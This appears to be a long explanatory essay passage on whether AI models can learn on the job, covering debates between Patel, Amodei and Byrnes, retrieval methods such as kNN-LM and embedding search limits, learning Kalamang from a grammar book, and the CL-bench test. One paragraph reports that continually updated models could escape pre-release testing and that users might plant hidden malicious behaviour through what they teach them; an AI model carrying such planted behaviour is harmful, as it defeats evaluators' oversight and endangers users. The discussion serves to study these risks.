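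| Forecaster | Date of forecast | When AI will learn on the job like a person |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | Even odds by 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | 2025 | Even odds by the end of 2028 |
| Patel | December 2025 | Perhaps another 5 to 10 years for human-level learning |
| Amodei | February 2026 | About even odds within one to three years, for the video editor |

Patel's December range of late 2030 to late 2035 includes his earlier date, so it is hardly a revision. When he spoke to Amodei, he did raise the model's score for choosing clips to seven out of ten, but he repeated that he could not help it improve as he could an employee. In August 2026 he returned to the saxophone example in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, without giving new dates. In this version the pupils write the notes themselves, as agents now do between sessions. He claims that even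 an infinite line of pupils could never write notes that would let the next one play well on the first attempt.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle.

### A longer context

Amodei's main reply to Patel was that reading can replace much of the learning people do on the job. A new programmer may need six months to understand a company's code, he said, but a model can read the code into its context and start working. He compared in-context learning to human learning at work, though he called it somewhat weaker and shorter-term. A million tokens might take a person days or weeks to read. He thought this ability and the broad skills models gain in training might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he wasn't sure.

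Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code serves as a memory outside the programmer's head, and he didn't know how many other jobs have one. Nobody has written down most of what a video editor learns in six months. Amodei answered that a capable system would gather this knowledge by watching earlier episodes, studying past edits, reading listeners' comments and asking the staff questions. This would give the model far more to work with than the saxophone notes, which record only mistakes. The model would still have to turn what it read into good editing, and according to the saxophone argument, reading isn't enough for that.

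They also disagreed about how long a context can usefully be. Patel said that contexts grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023, then stayed roughly the same. He said people report worse performance with much longer contexts, and wondered what would make 10 or 100 million tokens work. Amodei called this an engineering problem, not a research problem. A model may do badly at lengths it wasn't trained on, so developers have to train it on longer texts and find enough chip memory to store the temporary calculations it makes as it reads.

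Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) write in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that researchers now largely treat continual learning as a matter of managing the context. *Prosaic Continual Learning* makes a more modest case for this approach, arguing that better notes and better use of them will make stored memories quite useful during 2026 and 2027. It also reports that the model Kimi K2.5 treats notes at the start of its context as important even when they have nothing to do with the task. Kimi kept bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple, while Claude ignored the note.

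### Information and knowledge

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, argued in an essay published after Amodei's interview in 2026 that people who propose longer contexts and better notes have misunderstood the problem. They want to stop models losing track of *information*, such as what a customer asked for last week. In his view, real continual learning also builds *knowledge*, meaning new ways of understanding the world and acting in it.

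Byrnes's model of real learning is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and other board games by playing against itself. It began with random weights, which an update rule changed after each batch of games. After enough games, it played at an expert level without ever having seen an expert play. Byrnes emphasizes how much such a system can learn and how later learning builds on earlier learning. He thinks the human brain learns in broadly the same way. For example, he says that no system of scratchpads could replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old becomes a 35-year-old world expert. He also says that no length of context could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

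Byrnes then applies the idea to Amodei's country of geniuses. He argues that people of that ability, sealed in a building for a hundred years, would come out with new sciences and new schools of philosophy, but that frozen models with long contexts could not do the same. He asks whether a model could understand, criticise and extend a wholly unfamiliar science if its only source was a giant textbook in its context, and answers "absolutely not". This is his opinion, but experiments can test it on a smaller scale.

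Some researchers hope that a model could learn *how to learn* during training and then continue with its weights frozen. Byrnes replies with another thought experiment:

1. A program learns the video game Breakout over a million steps, and its weights change at each step.
2. A language model trains on a record of all this, so that it can predict the program's next move at any stage.
3. Developers freeze the language model and ask it to carry on where the record stops.

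To succeed, the frozen model would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only the temporary calculations it makes as it reads. Byrnes thinks it could imitate the player at a stage it has seen, but could not continue the player's improvement for long. He accepts that in-context learning can mimic a few steps of training, so frozen models might one day match what his sealed geniuses could do in a minute.

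Learning one person's taste over six months, as Patel's video editor does, takes much more than a few steps but far less than inventing a science. The teenager is also an extreme case, because a present-day model already knows more about most subjects than any 15-year-old. A store of notes may be enough to adapt an expert to a new office, even if it could never produce an expert.

One reader asked Byrnes whether an agent with a database could count as continually learning. Such an agent might record its user's favourite colour and look it up when needed, so it would have acquired a fact it can use even though its weights are fixed. Byrnes replied that this wasn't what he meant by real continual learning, and that he had no opinion on what else to call it. The reader then imagined the database filling with the usable knowledge of a thousand textbooks that nobody has written yet, and complained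 that Byrnes wouldn't count even this as real learning.

The name matters less than whether the agent could use the thousandth book. If each book is 200,000 tokens long and the agent's context holds a million, it can have five books open at once. That may be enough if the books are independent, like manuals for a thousand different machines. But if each book relies on concepts from all the earlier ones, as in advanced mathematics, the agent would need the other 999 in some form to understand the last. Summaries would help only with concepts the agent could use from a short description. A mathematician who has studied the earlier books can understand the last one without going back to them, because study has changed how she reads. Byrnes's argument is therefore most convincing for knowledge that builds on itself, and much less convincing for the separate facts and procedures that fill most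 databases.

### Less useful, less general or less dangerous

People draw three conclusions from the claim that notes can't replace practice. The mildest is that frozen models make less useful workers. Patel estimated in 2025 that if AI progress stopped completely, fewer than a quarter of office jobs would disappear, because models could do many tasks but could not get better at a job by doing it. Amodei disagrees about the size of the effect and thinks existing methods could bring in trillions of dollars in revenue.

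The next claim is that such models are not AGI. This depends heavily on the definition, so two people could agree about everything the models can do and still disagree about whether they are AGI. Patel's definition requires a system to be able to take over nearly all office jobs. If most of those jobs require learning at work, a system that can't learn there doesn't meet it. *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* argues that today's models already are AGI and that continual learning of the kind Patel wants doesn't matter for the path AI is now on. Its author expects such learning to arrive eventually as part of a new type of AI.

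Neither conclusion implies that frozen models are harmless. Patel wrote in his June 2025 essay that it still makes sense to prepare for a misaligned *superintelligence* in 2028, meaning an AI far more capable than people that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. But he was very unsure of his dates, and he thinks a system that learned on the job could become superintelligent quickly, since every copy could share what the others learned. So his worry doesn't show that he considers frozen models dangerous, because he may fear that the obstacle will be overcome early. Byrnes warns readers not to infer from his essay that language models can't reach superintelligence. Amodei addressed the question more directly, telling Patel that the national security and safety problems he has written about might all arise without continual learning.

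Some researchers conclude that the inability to learn makes models safe. An announcement from the University of Bath (2024) says that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and therefore pose no existential threat to humanity. It describes work by a team that Iryna Gurevych led at the Technical University of Darmstadt, with Harish Tayyar Madabushi of Bath as a co-author. They were responding specifically to the fear that models would unexpectedly develop dangerous abilities, such as planning, as they grew larger.

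Earlier studies had found that large models could do tasks nobody had trained them for, such as answering questions about social situations. Gurevych's team ran thousands of experiments and concluded that these abilities came from a combination of in-context learning, memory and skill with language. On their account, a model follows instructions and examples that somebody has supplied, rather than developing new abilities by itself. If so, people can control what it does through what they ask for. Gurevych said the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all", and the team still expected criminals to misuse models for fraud and fake news.

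This is a serious argument against the fear of sudden, unexplained abilities. But the announcement also predicted that models were highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills, and that prediction now looks wrong. Less than a year later Patel, who is sceptical about models' ability to learn, described o3 and Gemini 2.5 breaking problems down and abandoning approaches that weren't working. The argument also depends on a person supplying the instructions, but an agent may find them in a file or write them itself. The experiments didn't address whether a model needs new skills to do serious harm.

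Fixed weights do have one safety advantage, because the model people use has the same weights as the one testers examined. A 2025 conference talk, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, warns that many methods of evaluating models and keeping their behaviour in line with human intentions assume that the model stays the same. Patel similarly wrote in his August 2026 essay that if a company updated its model every day from millions of work sessions, a test before release would soon be out of date, and users might plant hidden malicious behaviour through what they taught it. The behaviour of a frozen model that keeps notes can also change after testing if its notes change.

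## What does retrieval add to a model, and what must the model already be able to do?

Retrieval augmentation lets a model draw on a store of text far larger than it could read at once, because software searches the store again for each question. How much this helps depends on what the search finds and what the model can do with it.

### One answer, step by step

*Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024) discusses two test questions. "Who is the largest supermarket chain in the UK?" requires only one fact, that it is Tesco. The other question asks which American character actor starred in the television series *Stargate SG-1* and made a guest appearance in an episode of *Twin Peaks*. The answer, Don S. Davis, depends on two facts that Wikipedia gives in separate paragraphs.

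A simple retrieval system treats both questions the same way. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, built a very large one, which works as follows:

1. Software cuts the documents into passages. Lyu's team started with 639 million documents and got about 1.9 billion passages of 256 words.
2. An *encoder*, which is a separate neural network, turns each passage into a *vector*, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Its training has led it to give similar vectors to texts about similar things.
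3. The encoder turns the question into a vector too. Software scores a passage by multiplying its numbers by the question's, pair by pair, and adding up the results. If vectors had only two numbers, a question at (0.8, 0.6) and a passage at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while a passage at (1, 0) would score 0.8.
4. Software copies the highest-scoring passages, usually three or ten, into the context and puts the best one next to the question.
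5. The model reads the passages and the question and writes an answer.

Scoring billions of passages exactly takes too long, so Lyu's team ran a fast, approximate search to pick up to 1,000 candidates and then scored those exactly with a larger encoder.

One passage about market shares settles the supermarket question. The actor question is harder, because a search for the whole question may return several passages about *Stargate* and none about *Twin Peaks*. The model's own skill can affect the result in four places:

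- *Asking.* The simplest systems search for the user's exact words. An agent can write its own queries, and for the actor question it should look up the two casts separately.
- *Judging relevance.* A news story may call Asda a "supermarket giant". The model has to notice that this doesn't make Asda the largest.
- *Combining.* No passage may name Davis as the answer. The model has to compare two cast lists and find the name that appears in both.
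- *Applying.* Copying the name "Tesco" takes almost no skill. But if a passage gives the formula for the volume of a sphere, the model still has to put in the right numbers and do the sum.

Ryle's regress applies here too, since advice on how to judge passages would be one more passage for the model to judge.

Small models are not always good at choosing passages or writing search queries. When Lyu and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model rate each passage's helpfulness from 1 to 10 and keep only the best, its score rose from 53.1% to 54.6% on a test of general academic questions but fell from 55.9% to 53.0% on competition mathematics. Breaking each question into up to three web searches raised the average score only from 51.3% to 51.6%, and the researchers suspect that a stronger model would have written better queries.

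### Mixing the store's predictions with the model's

An older method lets a store influence a model that never reads the stored text. It is the *nearest-neighbour language model*, or kNN-LM, which Khandelwal and colleagues introduced in 2020. Software goes through the stored documents one token at a time. At each position it saves a vector that represents the text so far, together with the token that came next. When the model is about to write a token, software finds the *k* saved vectors closest to the vector for the model's own text. Each of these neighbours votes for the token that followed it. The final probability of a token *w* is:

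P(*w*) = λ × S(*w*) + (1 − λ) × M(*w*)

Here M(*w*) is the probability of *w* from the model alone, S(*w*) is the share of the neighbours' votes that go to *w*, and λ is the weight on the store. A neighbour at distance *d* gets a vote of size e^(−*d*), so close neighbours count for much more than distant ones.

Suppose the text so far is "The largest supermarket chain in the UK is", and treat each name as one token. The search finds three neighbours. "Asda" followed one at distance 1, and "Tesco" and "Morrisons" followed the others, each at distance 2. Their votes are 0.37, 0.14 and 0.14, or 58%, 21% and 21% of the total. If λ is 0.3, the mixture comes out like this:

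| Next word | Model alone | Store | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesco | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.21 = 0.34 |
| Asda | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.58 = 0.38 |
| Morrisons | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.21 = 0.13 |
| Anything else | 0.20 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.14 |

The model alone would have predicted Tesco, but the mixture predicts Asda. These probabilities are invented, but Geng and colleagues observed the same error. One of the neighbours in their case was a news story in which "Asda" followed the words "Supermarket giant". The wording was similar enough for the story to raise the probability of "Asda", and the method does not check whether a passage answers the question.

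They tested the method on three models with seven or eight billion parameters. One store held 610 million tokens of Wikipedia, news and reviews, and the other held 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks. Each store made the models better at predicting text similar to what it held. For Llama-2-7B, the general store cut *perplexity* on Wikipedia articles from 10.6 to 9.7. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

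On nine tasks that Geng and colleagues called memory-intensive, such as deciding whether a review is favourable, the stores mostly helped, usually by a point or two. Some of these gains had little to do with memory. The mathematics textbooks raised Llama-2's accuracy on one set of film reviews from 79.7% to 82.6%. The researchers examined a case where the textbooks had corrected an answer, found that the neighbours were cheerful sentences unrelated to the review, and called the success coincidental.

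Reasoning tasks showed no such benefit. On school mathematics problems, Llama-2 fell from 14.8% to 12.1% with the general store and to 13.5% with the textbooks. On HotpotQA, the source of the actor question, it went from 22.7% to 22.5% with the general store. Most of the other changes were also small, which suggests that the stores failed to help rather than that they did much harm. One question shows why the stores didn't help. It listed three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets and asked how many instruments there were. The model alone correctly answered 11. With the store it answered 10, because the neighbours it retrieved included phrases such as "with a total completion time of", which happened to come before other numbers.

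Geng and colleagues then tested whether better searching would solve the problem. They put the test questions and their answers into the store, so that the right answer was always among the neighbours. Llama-3-8B improved a great deal:

| Test | Model alone | With the answer always among the neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 55.8% | 95.6% |
| Natural Questions (mostly single facts) | 23.6% | 46.4% |
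| HotpotQA (several facts combined) | 25.1% | 49.9% |

Geng and colleagues concluded that poor retrieval can't fully explain the errors, since about half the answers on two of the tests were still wrong. But scores were no better on Natural Questions than on HotpotQA, so difficulty with combining facts can't fully explain them either. The method also contributed to the errors. The researchers set λ, the weight given to retrieval, between 0.1 and 0.3, so the model's own prediction counted for at least 70%, and the right answer shared the rest with as many as 2,047 other neighbours. The model also never saw the passages, so it couldn't compare them or reason about them. The results therefore describe an older form of retrieval on small models, and are weak evidence about a current model that reads whole documents in its context.

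### Why facts suit lookup

Research on what models learn from their training documents gives a better reason to expect retrieval to favour facts. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions required simple calculations, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points.

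To find out exactly how much a document contributed to an answer, researchers would have to retrain the model without it. Ruis and colleagues instead used *influence functions*, which estimate how the probability of an answer would change if one document had counted slightly more or less in training. They ranked 5 million training documents this way for every question and searched the top 500 for the answer:

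| | 7-billion model | 35-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample did include documents containing the result of one of the steps, but these ranked below the top 500 for influence. The influential documents often showed *how* to do the calculation. For slopes, documents with the formula (*y*₂ − *y*₁) / (*x*₂ − *x*₁), in code or in mathematical notation, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, whereas most factual questions depended on different documents.

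One of the factual questions was when Yale's Beinecke Library opened. A single sentence can answer it, but even a skilled model can't work out the date without some record of it. Slope questions can involve infinitely many pairs of points, so a store of solved slopes would almost never contain the pair someone asks about, but a model that has learned the method can handle them all.

The study sampled only a small part of the training data, so it may have missed a rare document with a large influence. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the documents they found were so plainly relevant. They also looked only at simple mathematics. And because they studied training, their results don't show whether a page explaining slopes would help a model that read it in its context. That page might be all the model needs if it can already subtract and divide. If models learn methods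 from text, it may help to teach them methods first. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trains models on abstract, rule-based data before ordinary text, and reports that this improves their later learning from language, code and mathematics.

There is also a mathematical argument for keeping facts outside the weights. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) begins by counting the different versions of a model that are possible. A model with *P* weights that can each hold *b* bits has at most 2^(*bP*) versions. To be able to memorise any possible table of facts, the design must allow at least one version for each table, so the number of weights must grow in proportion to the number of unrelated facts.

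Houliston and colleagues' own experiments use invented people with four attributes each. Each person has one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations, which takes about 2.8 + 14.0 + 7.7 + 6.6 = 31 bits to specify. They cite an estimate that real models store about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, each person takes up about 16 weights, and a million people take up 16 million. Related facts need less room, so smaller models could memorise the table when members of a family shared a birthplace, an address and an occupation.

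A model that can query a database doesn't have this limit. Houliston and colleagues prove that a fairly small transformer (the standard design for language models) can look up any number of facts. The size it needs depends on how many *kinds* of fact there are, such as birthplaces and occupations, not on how many people are in the database. To answer "Where was Thierry de Sienne born?", the model has to recognise that the question is about a birthplace, write a database query for the birthplace listed under that name, and copy the result into a sentence.

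Houliston and colleagues trained tiny models to use such a database and found that even writing a query had to be learned. When the database held few facts, the models memorised its contents anyway and did badly when given a new database. With more than about 1,000 facts, they learned the general rule for writing a query and could use it on databases they had never seen. Beyond that point, the number of weights they needed stopped growing. If a skill is the ability to perform well across varied cases, then writing a query is a skill, and these models held it in their weights.

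The proof covers a very easy kind of lookup. The database is always right, every question fits a fixed pattern, and each answer is a single entry. The model never has to judge whether a result is relevant or combine it with another.

### What the search can miss

Even a skilled model can't use a passage that the search fails to return. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows that some of these failures result from representing each passage as a single vector.

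Suppose each vector were a single number, so that passages A, B and C lay along a line in that order. A search for the two passages closest to a query could return A and B, or B and C, but never A and C, because B is always closer to the query than one of them. Longer vectors allow more combinations, but for any fixed length, a large enough store contains combinations of passages that no query can return.

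Weller and colleagues give a lower bound on the length. Suppose a store has *n* documents and some query must be able to return any chosen set of *k*, with every right document outscoring every wrong one by at least 2γ. Then the vectors need at least

*d* ≥ log C(*n*, *k*) / log(1 + 1/γ)

numbers, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* documents from *n*. With a million documents and a margin of 0.2, this comes to 12 numbers for every possible pair, 425 for every set of 100 and 3,296 for every set of 1,000. Search across the whole web usually uses vectors of fewer than 1,000 numbers, and the longest in research have about 4,096. The true requirement is higher than the bound. For pairs chosen from 100 documents the formula gives 4, but when the researchers let a computer adjust the vectors freely to fit the answers, it needed more than 18.

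Nobody would ever ask for most of these combinations, so the theorem doesn't show that ordinary searches fail. To see what happens with simple questions, Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing things the person likes, such as Hawaiian pizza or sports cars. Each of the 1,000 questions asks who likes one thing, and two profiles are correct. The best single-vector systems struggled to get even 20% of the correct profiles into their first 100 results. With only 46 profiles to search, the best system still got fewer than 60% of the correct ones into its first two results.

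The length of the vectors can't fully explain this. Twelve numbers per vector were enough for the 46 profiles when a computer fitted the vectors directly, yet real encoders failed with thousands of numbers per vector. Their vectors were long enough to represent the right arrangement, but the encoders hadn't learned it. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) studies this gap and treats the geometry as only an upper limit on what a trained encoder can achieve.

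Other kinds of search have different weaknesses. BM25, an old keyword method, was nearly perfect on LIMIT because the questions and profiles used the same words. When the researchers replaced words with synonyms in the 46-profile version, so that "glasses" became "spectacles", BM25's score dropped by more than 89%, while one leading encoder's dropped by about 39%.

Weller and colleagues also gave all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, in a single context. It answered every question correctly. The model could easily judge relevance once it could read the text, so the failure on the small test came from the search. No model can read billions of passages for each question, so engineers first narrow the choice with a search that takes little compute. An agent can get around some of the limits by searching more than once. In the example with the line, it could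 find A with one query and C with another if it knew to look for both.

Finding a useful procedure may be harder than finding a fact. A passage that answers the supermarket question will probably mention supermarkets. But in one task from BRIGHT, another search test that Weller and colleagues describe, the system is given a programming problem and must find others that share a step with it. The right ones may be about entirely different subjects, so the system has to recognise that two problems need the same method, which is a large part of knowing how to solve them.

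### Retrieval on reasoning tests

Several earlier studies found that retrieval was no help on reasoning tests, or even lowered scores. Lyu and colleagues thought the stores were to blame, since many contained only Wikipedia. Theirs held 380 billion words from filtered web pages, textbooks, academic papers, mathematics sites, code and discussion forums. They tested it on, among others, MMLU Pro (ten-choice questions in 14 subjects), MATH (competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer by searching the web). These are the scores of two Llama models, alone and with ten passages:

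| Test | 8-billion model alone | With passages | 70-billion model alone | With passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 39.8% | 53.1% | 57.8% | 65.4% |
| MATH | 46.9% | 55.9% | 72.3% | 77.0% |
| GPQA physics | 26.7% | 29.4% | 64.2% | 62.0% |
| GPQA biology | 47.4% | 47.4% | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| GPQA chemistry | 25.7% | 29.0% | 50.8% | 45.4% |

The gains on MMLU Pro and MATH are large enough to show that document retrieval helps with more than factual questions. On GPQA, the larger model got worse in all three subjects. However, QwQ 32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, improved from 58.1% to 63.1% on selected GPQA questions and from 91.0% to 93.2% on selected MATH questions.

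The two Llama models also give a rough idea of how far retrieved text can substitute for a more capable model. The passages closed about three quarters of the gap between the small model and the large one on MMLU Pro, about a third on MATH, and less than a tenth on GPQA physics. These fractions are only a guide, because the larger model came from a later release and differed in more than size. They suggest that the text made up for much of the small model's missing knowledge but much less of its weakness in reasoning.

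Some of the improvement could have come from test questions in the store. Lyu and colleagues removed any paragraph that closely matched a test question, judging by shared runs of 13 words. The filter lowered scores slightly on MMLU Pro and raised them on MATH and GPQA, so near-exact copies explain little of the gain. Reworded copies could have passed through, and Ruis and colleagues cite earlier evidence that reworded test questions in training data can escape such filters and affect scores.

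Overlap mattered much more when the system searched the live web. The small model scored 39.8% on MMLU Pro without retrieval. With Google results, it scored 46.4% before filtering and 42.8% after, so filtering removed more than half the apparent benefit. This filter was stricter and removed any paragraph that shared even one run of 13 words with the question, so it may also have removed some legitimately useful paragraphs.

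Lyu and colleagues give examples of both facts and worked solutions but don't count them, so it is harder to say how much of the remaining gain came from each. For a question about which problem hash tables (a way of storing data for quick lookup) are bad at solving, one passage contained the fact needed to answer it, that they are a poor choice for searching a range of values. For a question about the volume of a sphere inside a cylinder, the system found a forum post that derived the relationship between the two volumes. The results for separate sources also suggest that methods mattered. Mathematics pages alone raised the MATH score from 46.9% to 52.7%, while a standard collection of Wikipedia passages lowered it to 46.1%.

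Better selection of passages could help much more. For the multiple-choice tests, Lyu and colleagues used the answer key to pick the three passages out of 100 that most increased the model's probability of giving the right answer. The small model's average rose from 55.0% without retrieval to 71.2%, slightly above the large model's 70.1% without retrieval. No real system has the answer key, and this method favours passages that state the answer, but the result shows that the ordinary search, which reached 63.0%, left a lot of useful text unused. Adding more passages was no substitute for choosing better ones. With more than ten, scores on MATH and GPQA fell sharply because the model began to return blank answers.

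Even a very good passage can leave a model with a lot of work to do. One GPQA question was about the proportion of hydrogen atoms in their second excited state in the atmosphere of the star Sirius. The search found a similar problem with a full solution, but for the first excited state, so copying the result would give the wrong answer. To use the passage, the model had to identify which parts of the solution still applied, change the energy level and redo the calculation.

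## Can a model learn an unfamiliar task from written instructions alone?

A model that can adapt a worked solution about Sirius has already been trained on a great deal of physics, so the solution may only prompt it to use a method it had learned. Likewise, we can't learn much about whether a recipe would work for someone who has never cooked by watching an experienced cook follow it. To find out whether text can teach a skill, researchers have to give models a task that training didn't cover.

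In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) found that a grammar book helped Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, much more with a language it had almost certainly never seen than with two it had probably seen in training. On a 100-point scale, a book about Kalamang, the unseen language, raised the model's score for translating into it from 11.0 to 34.4. A book about Nepali raised the score only from 42.5 to 42.6, and with a book about Guarani the score fell from 26.6 to 22.2.

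### One grammar book

Kalamang is a language of Indonesian Papua with fewer than 200 speakers. It is essentially absent from the text that models train on, according to Ruder's *True Zero-shot MT*. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues built a translation test around a 500-page grammar of Kalamang by the linguist Eline Visser. According to *Cartridges* (2025), the test also includes a word list and 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations. The model reads some or all of this material and then translates new sentences.

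The usual measure is *chrF*, which counts how many short runs of characters a translation shares with a correct one. It gives partial credit for a nearly right word, so a score of 50 doesn't mean that half the sentences are correct. Tanzer's team also asked a linguist who didn't know the language to do the test from the same materials. The scores from 2023 and 2024 come from *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025). The later ones come from Meta's *Llama 4* page, which doesn't name the measure but presumably uses the same one.

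| Translator | Material | Score into Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| Tanzer's system, 2023 | Selected parts | 45.8 |
| Linguist | Same materials | 57.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2024 | Whole book | 59.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 2025 | Half the book | 54.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 2025 | Whole book | 50.8 |

The scores show that a model can make substantial progress in a new language by reading, but they don't establish that Gemini learned Kalamang better than a linguist did. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, describe both the 2023 and the 2024 models as falling short of the human. Aycock and colleagues note that each direction had only 50 test sentences, all short and easy, and that the linguist may have kept learning from the test itself. When Google's researchers added human ratings, the person who rated the model's translations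 was the same non-fluent translator whose work they were being compared with.

### Explanations and example sentences

A grammar book contains two kinds of material. It explains the language, for instance by describing where the verb goes, and it gives example sentences with translations. Aycock and colleagues separated them. The examples and word pairs came to about 18,000 words and the explanations to about 81,000. They then gave Gemini 1.5 Flash each part alone, and scored it with a version of chrF that also takes account of word order:

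| What the model read | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples accounted for most of the benefit, though they made up less than a fifth of the text. The model scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book than with the examples alone in one translation direction, but Aycock and colleagues could predict the scores from how many of the test's words appeared in the material. They concluded that the explanations helped by mentioning more Kalamang words, and that the model made no effective use of the grammar being explained.

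This is a poor result for anyone who hopes to teach models by explaining things to them. It is less bad for learning from text in general, because example sentences are text too. The book was also an odd choice for teaching the language, because Visser wrote it to describe Kalamang to other linguists and included no lessons.

The model could use some grammar when it was presented as a list of standard facts about the language, such as its word order. Aycock and colleagues replaced the explanations with this list, kept the examples, and asked the model to tell real Kalamang sentences from versions with the words rearranged. The model did up to 3 percentage points better than with the examples alone.

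### Grammar without examples

Visser's book is openly published, so newer models may have read it in training. Petty and colleagues avoided this problem by generating new languages in pairs, with made-up words and no example sentences. The model got only a list of rules and a sentence to translate. Each rule gives matching instructions for both languages. To illustrate the format, they use a fragment of English and Japanese:

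- A verb phrase is a verb followed by its object in English, and an object followed by its verb in Japanese.
- "I" corresponds to "watashi wa", "the box" to "hako wo", and "open" to "akemasu".

Applying both lines to "I open the box" gives "watashi wa hako wo akemasu". The rules allow only one correct translation, so the researchers could require every word to match.

OpenAI's GPT-5 was almost perfect on the smallest grammars, which had a few dozen rules, and on the shortest sentences. So a 2025 model can translate from a description alone. Aycock and colleagues had found no evidence that the older Gemini could do this. Accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew towards the several thousand rules and words that a human language needs, and noticeably for sentences longer than 20 words.

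GPT-5 had evidently learned how to rearrange a sentence, since changing the word order of the target language made almost no difference, even when the order was one that fewer than 1% of the world's languages have. Its most common mistakes were choosing the wrong word from the new vocabulary, leaving a word untranslated and dropping a word. It also did worse when verbs had to change their endings to match the subject. When the made-up words used Hebrew letters with vowel marks, it got no sentences right, although the grammar was no harder.

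These languages are much more regular than real ones, since each word has a fixed counterpart and its meaning never changes with context. GPT-5's training data also included formal grammars, because programmers use the same notation to define programming languages. Although the vocabulary and rules were new to it, the model had probably already learned how to follow rules of this kind.

### Training a model to learn from text

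If following a description is itself a skill, developers may be able to improve it. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 11 other rare languages and dialects. Each problem came with dictionary entries, a few example sentences and, where available, two passages from a grammar. The model tried each translation several times, and training strengthened whatever had led to the attempts with above-average chrF scores. The researchers then froze the model and tested it on languages they had left out, with the same kinds of help. On a 100-point scale, the results were:

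| Model | Into Kalamang | Into four other left-out languages (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 25.6 | 17 |
| Trained to copy correct translations | 28.6 | 4 |
| Trained by reward | 34.6 | 25 |

Training by reward made the model better at using material about a language that was not in the training set. Without that material, its Kalamang score was only 16.9, so it had not learned Kalamang from the other languages. Training it to copy correct translations worked better for the languages in the training set and their close relatives, but made it worse than before on the four unrelated languages. These four are a weaker test of handling an unfamiliar language than Kalamang, because Qwen's original training data may have included some of them.

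This is a small instance of the kind of training Amodei hopes for, which makes a model quicker to pick up the next thing. The gain also depended more on the dictionary and example sentences than on the grammar passages. When the researchers trained and tested the model without the dictionary, its score for translating into Kalamang dropped from 34.6 to 26.3. Without example sentences it dropped to 27.3, and without grammar passages to 33.2. Even the full score is far below the linguist's 57.0.

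### New rules, procedures and data

In early 2026, researchers at Fudan University and the Chinese company Tencent released *CL-bench*, which tests much more than translation (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Experts wrote 500 documents containing knowledge that models were unlikely to have, and 1,899 tasks that depend on it. They invented some of the material, such as the legal system of a fictional country, altered some real material, and took the rest from very recent or obscure sources. A document and its instructions average about 10,000 tokens together, and the longest come to 65,000.

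| Category | Tasks | Best model | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with specialist knowledge | 663 | 25.3% | 18% |
| Applying a system of rules | 566 | 23.7% | 17% |
| Carrying out a procedure | 471 | 23.8% | 19% |
| Finding laws in data, or working in a simulation | 199 | 18.1% | 12% |
| All tasks | 1,899 | 23.7% | 17.2% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was the best model in every category. Without the documents, the model the researchers tested solved less than 1% of the tasks, so the documents were supplying something it lacked.

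The low scores partly reflect strict marking. Each task has a checklist of about 17 items on average, and Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page explains that a task counts as solved only if the answer passes all of them. If passing one item had no bearing on passing another, a model would have to pass 96% of items to solve half of the 17-item tasks. In their own run, reported in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 solved 22.6% of tasks but passed 76% of the individual items. Similarly, a person who followed three quarters of a new safety procedure would have learned a lot from the manual but could still cause an accident.

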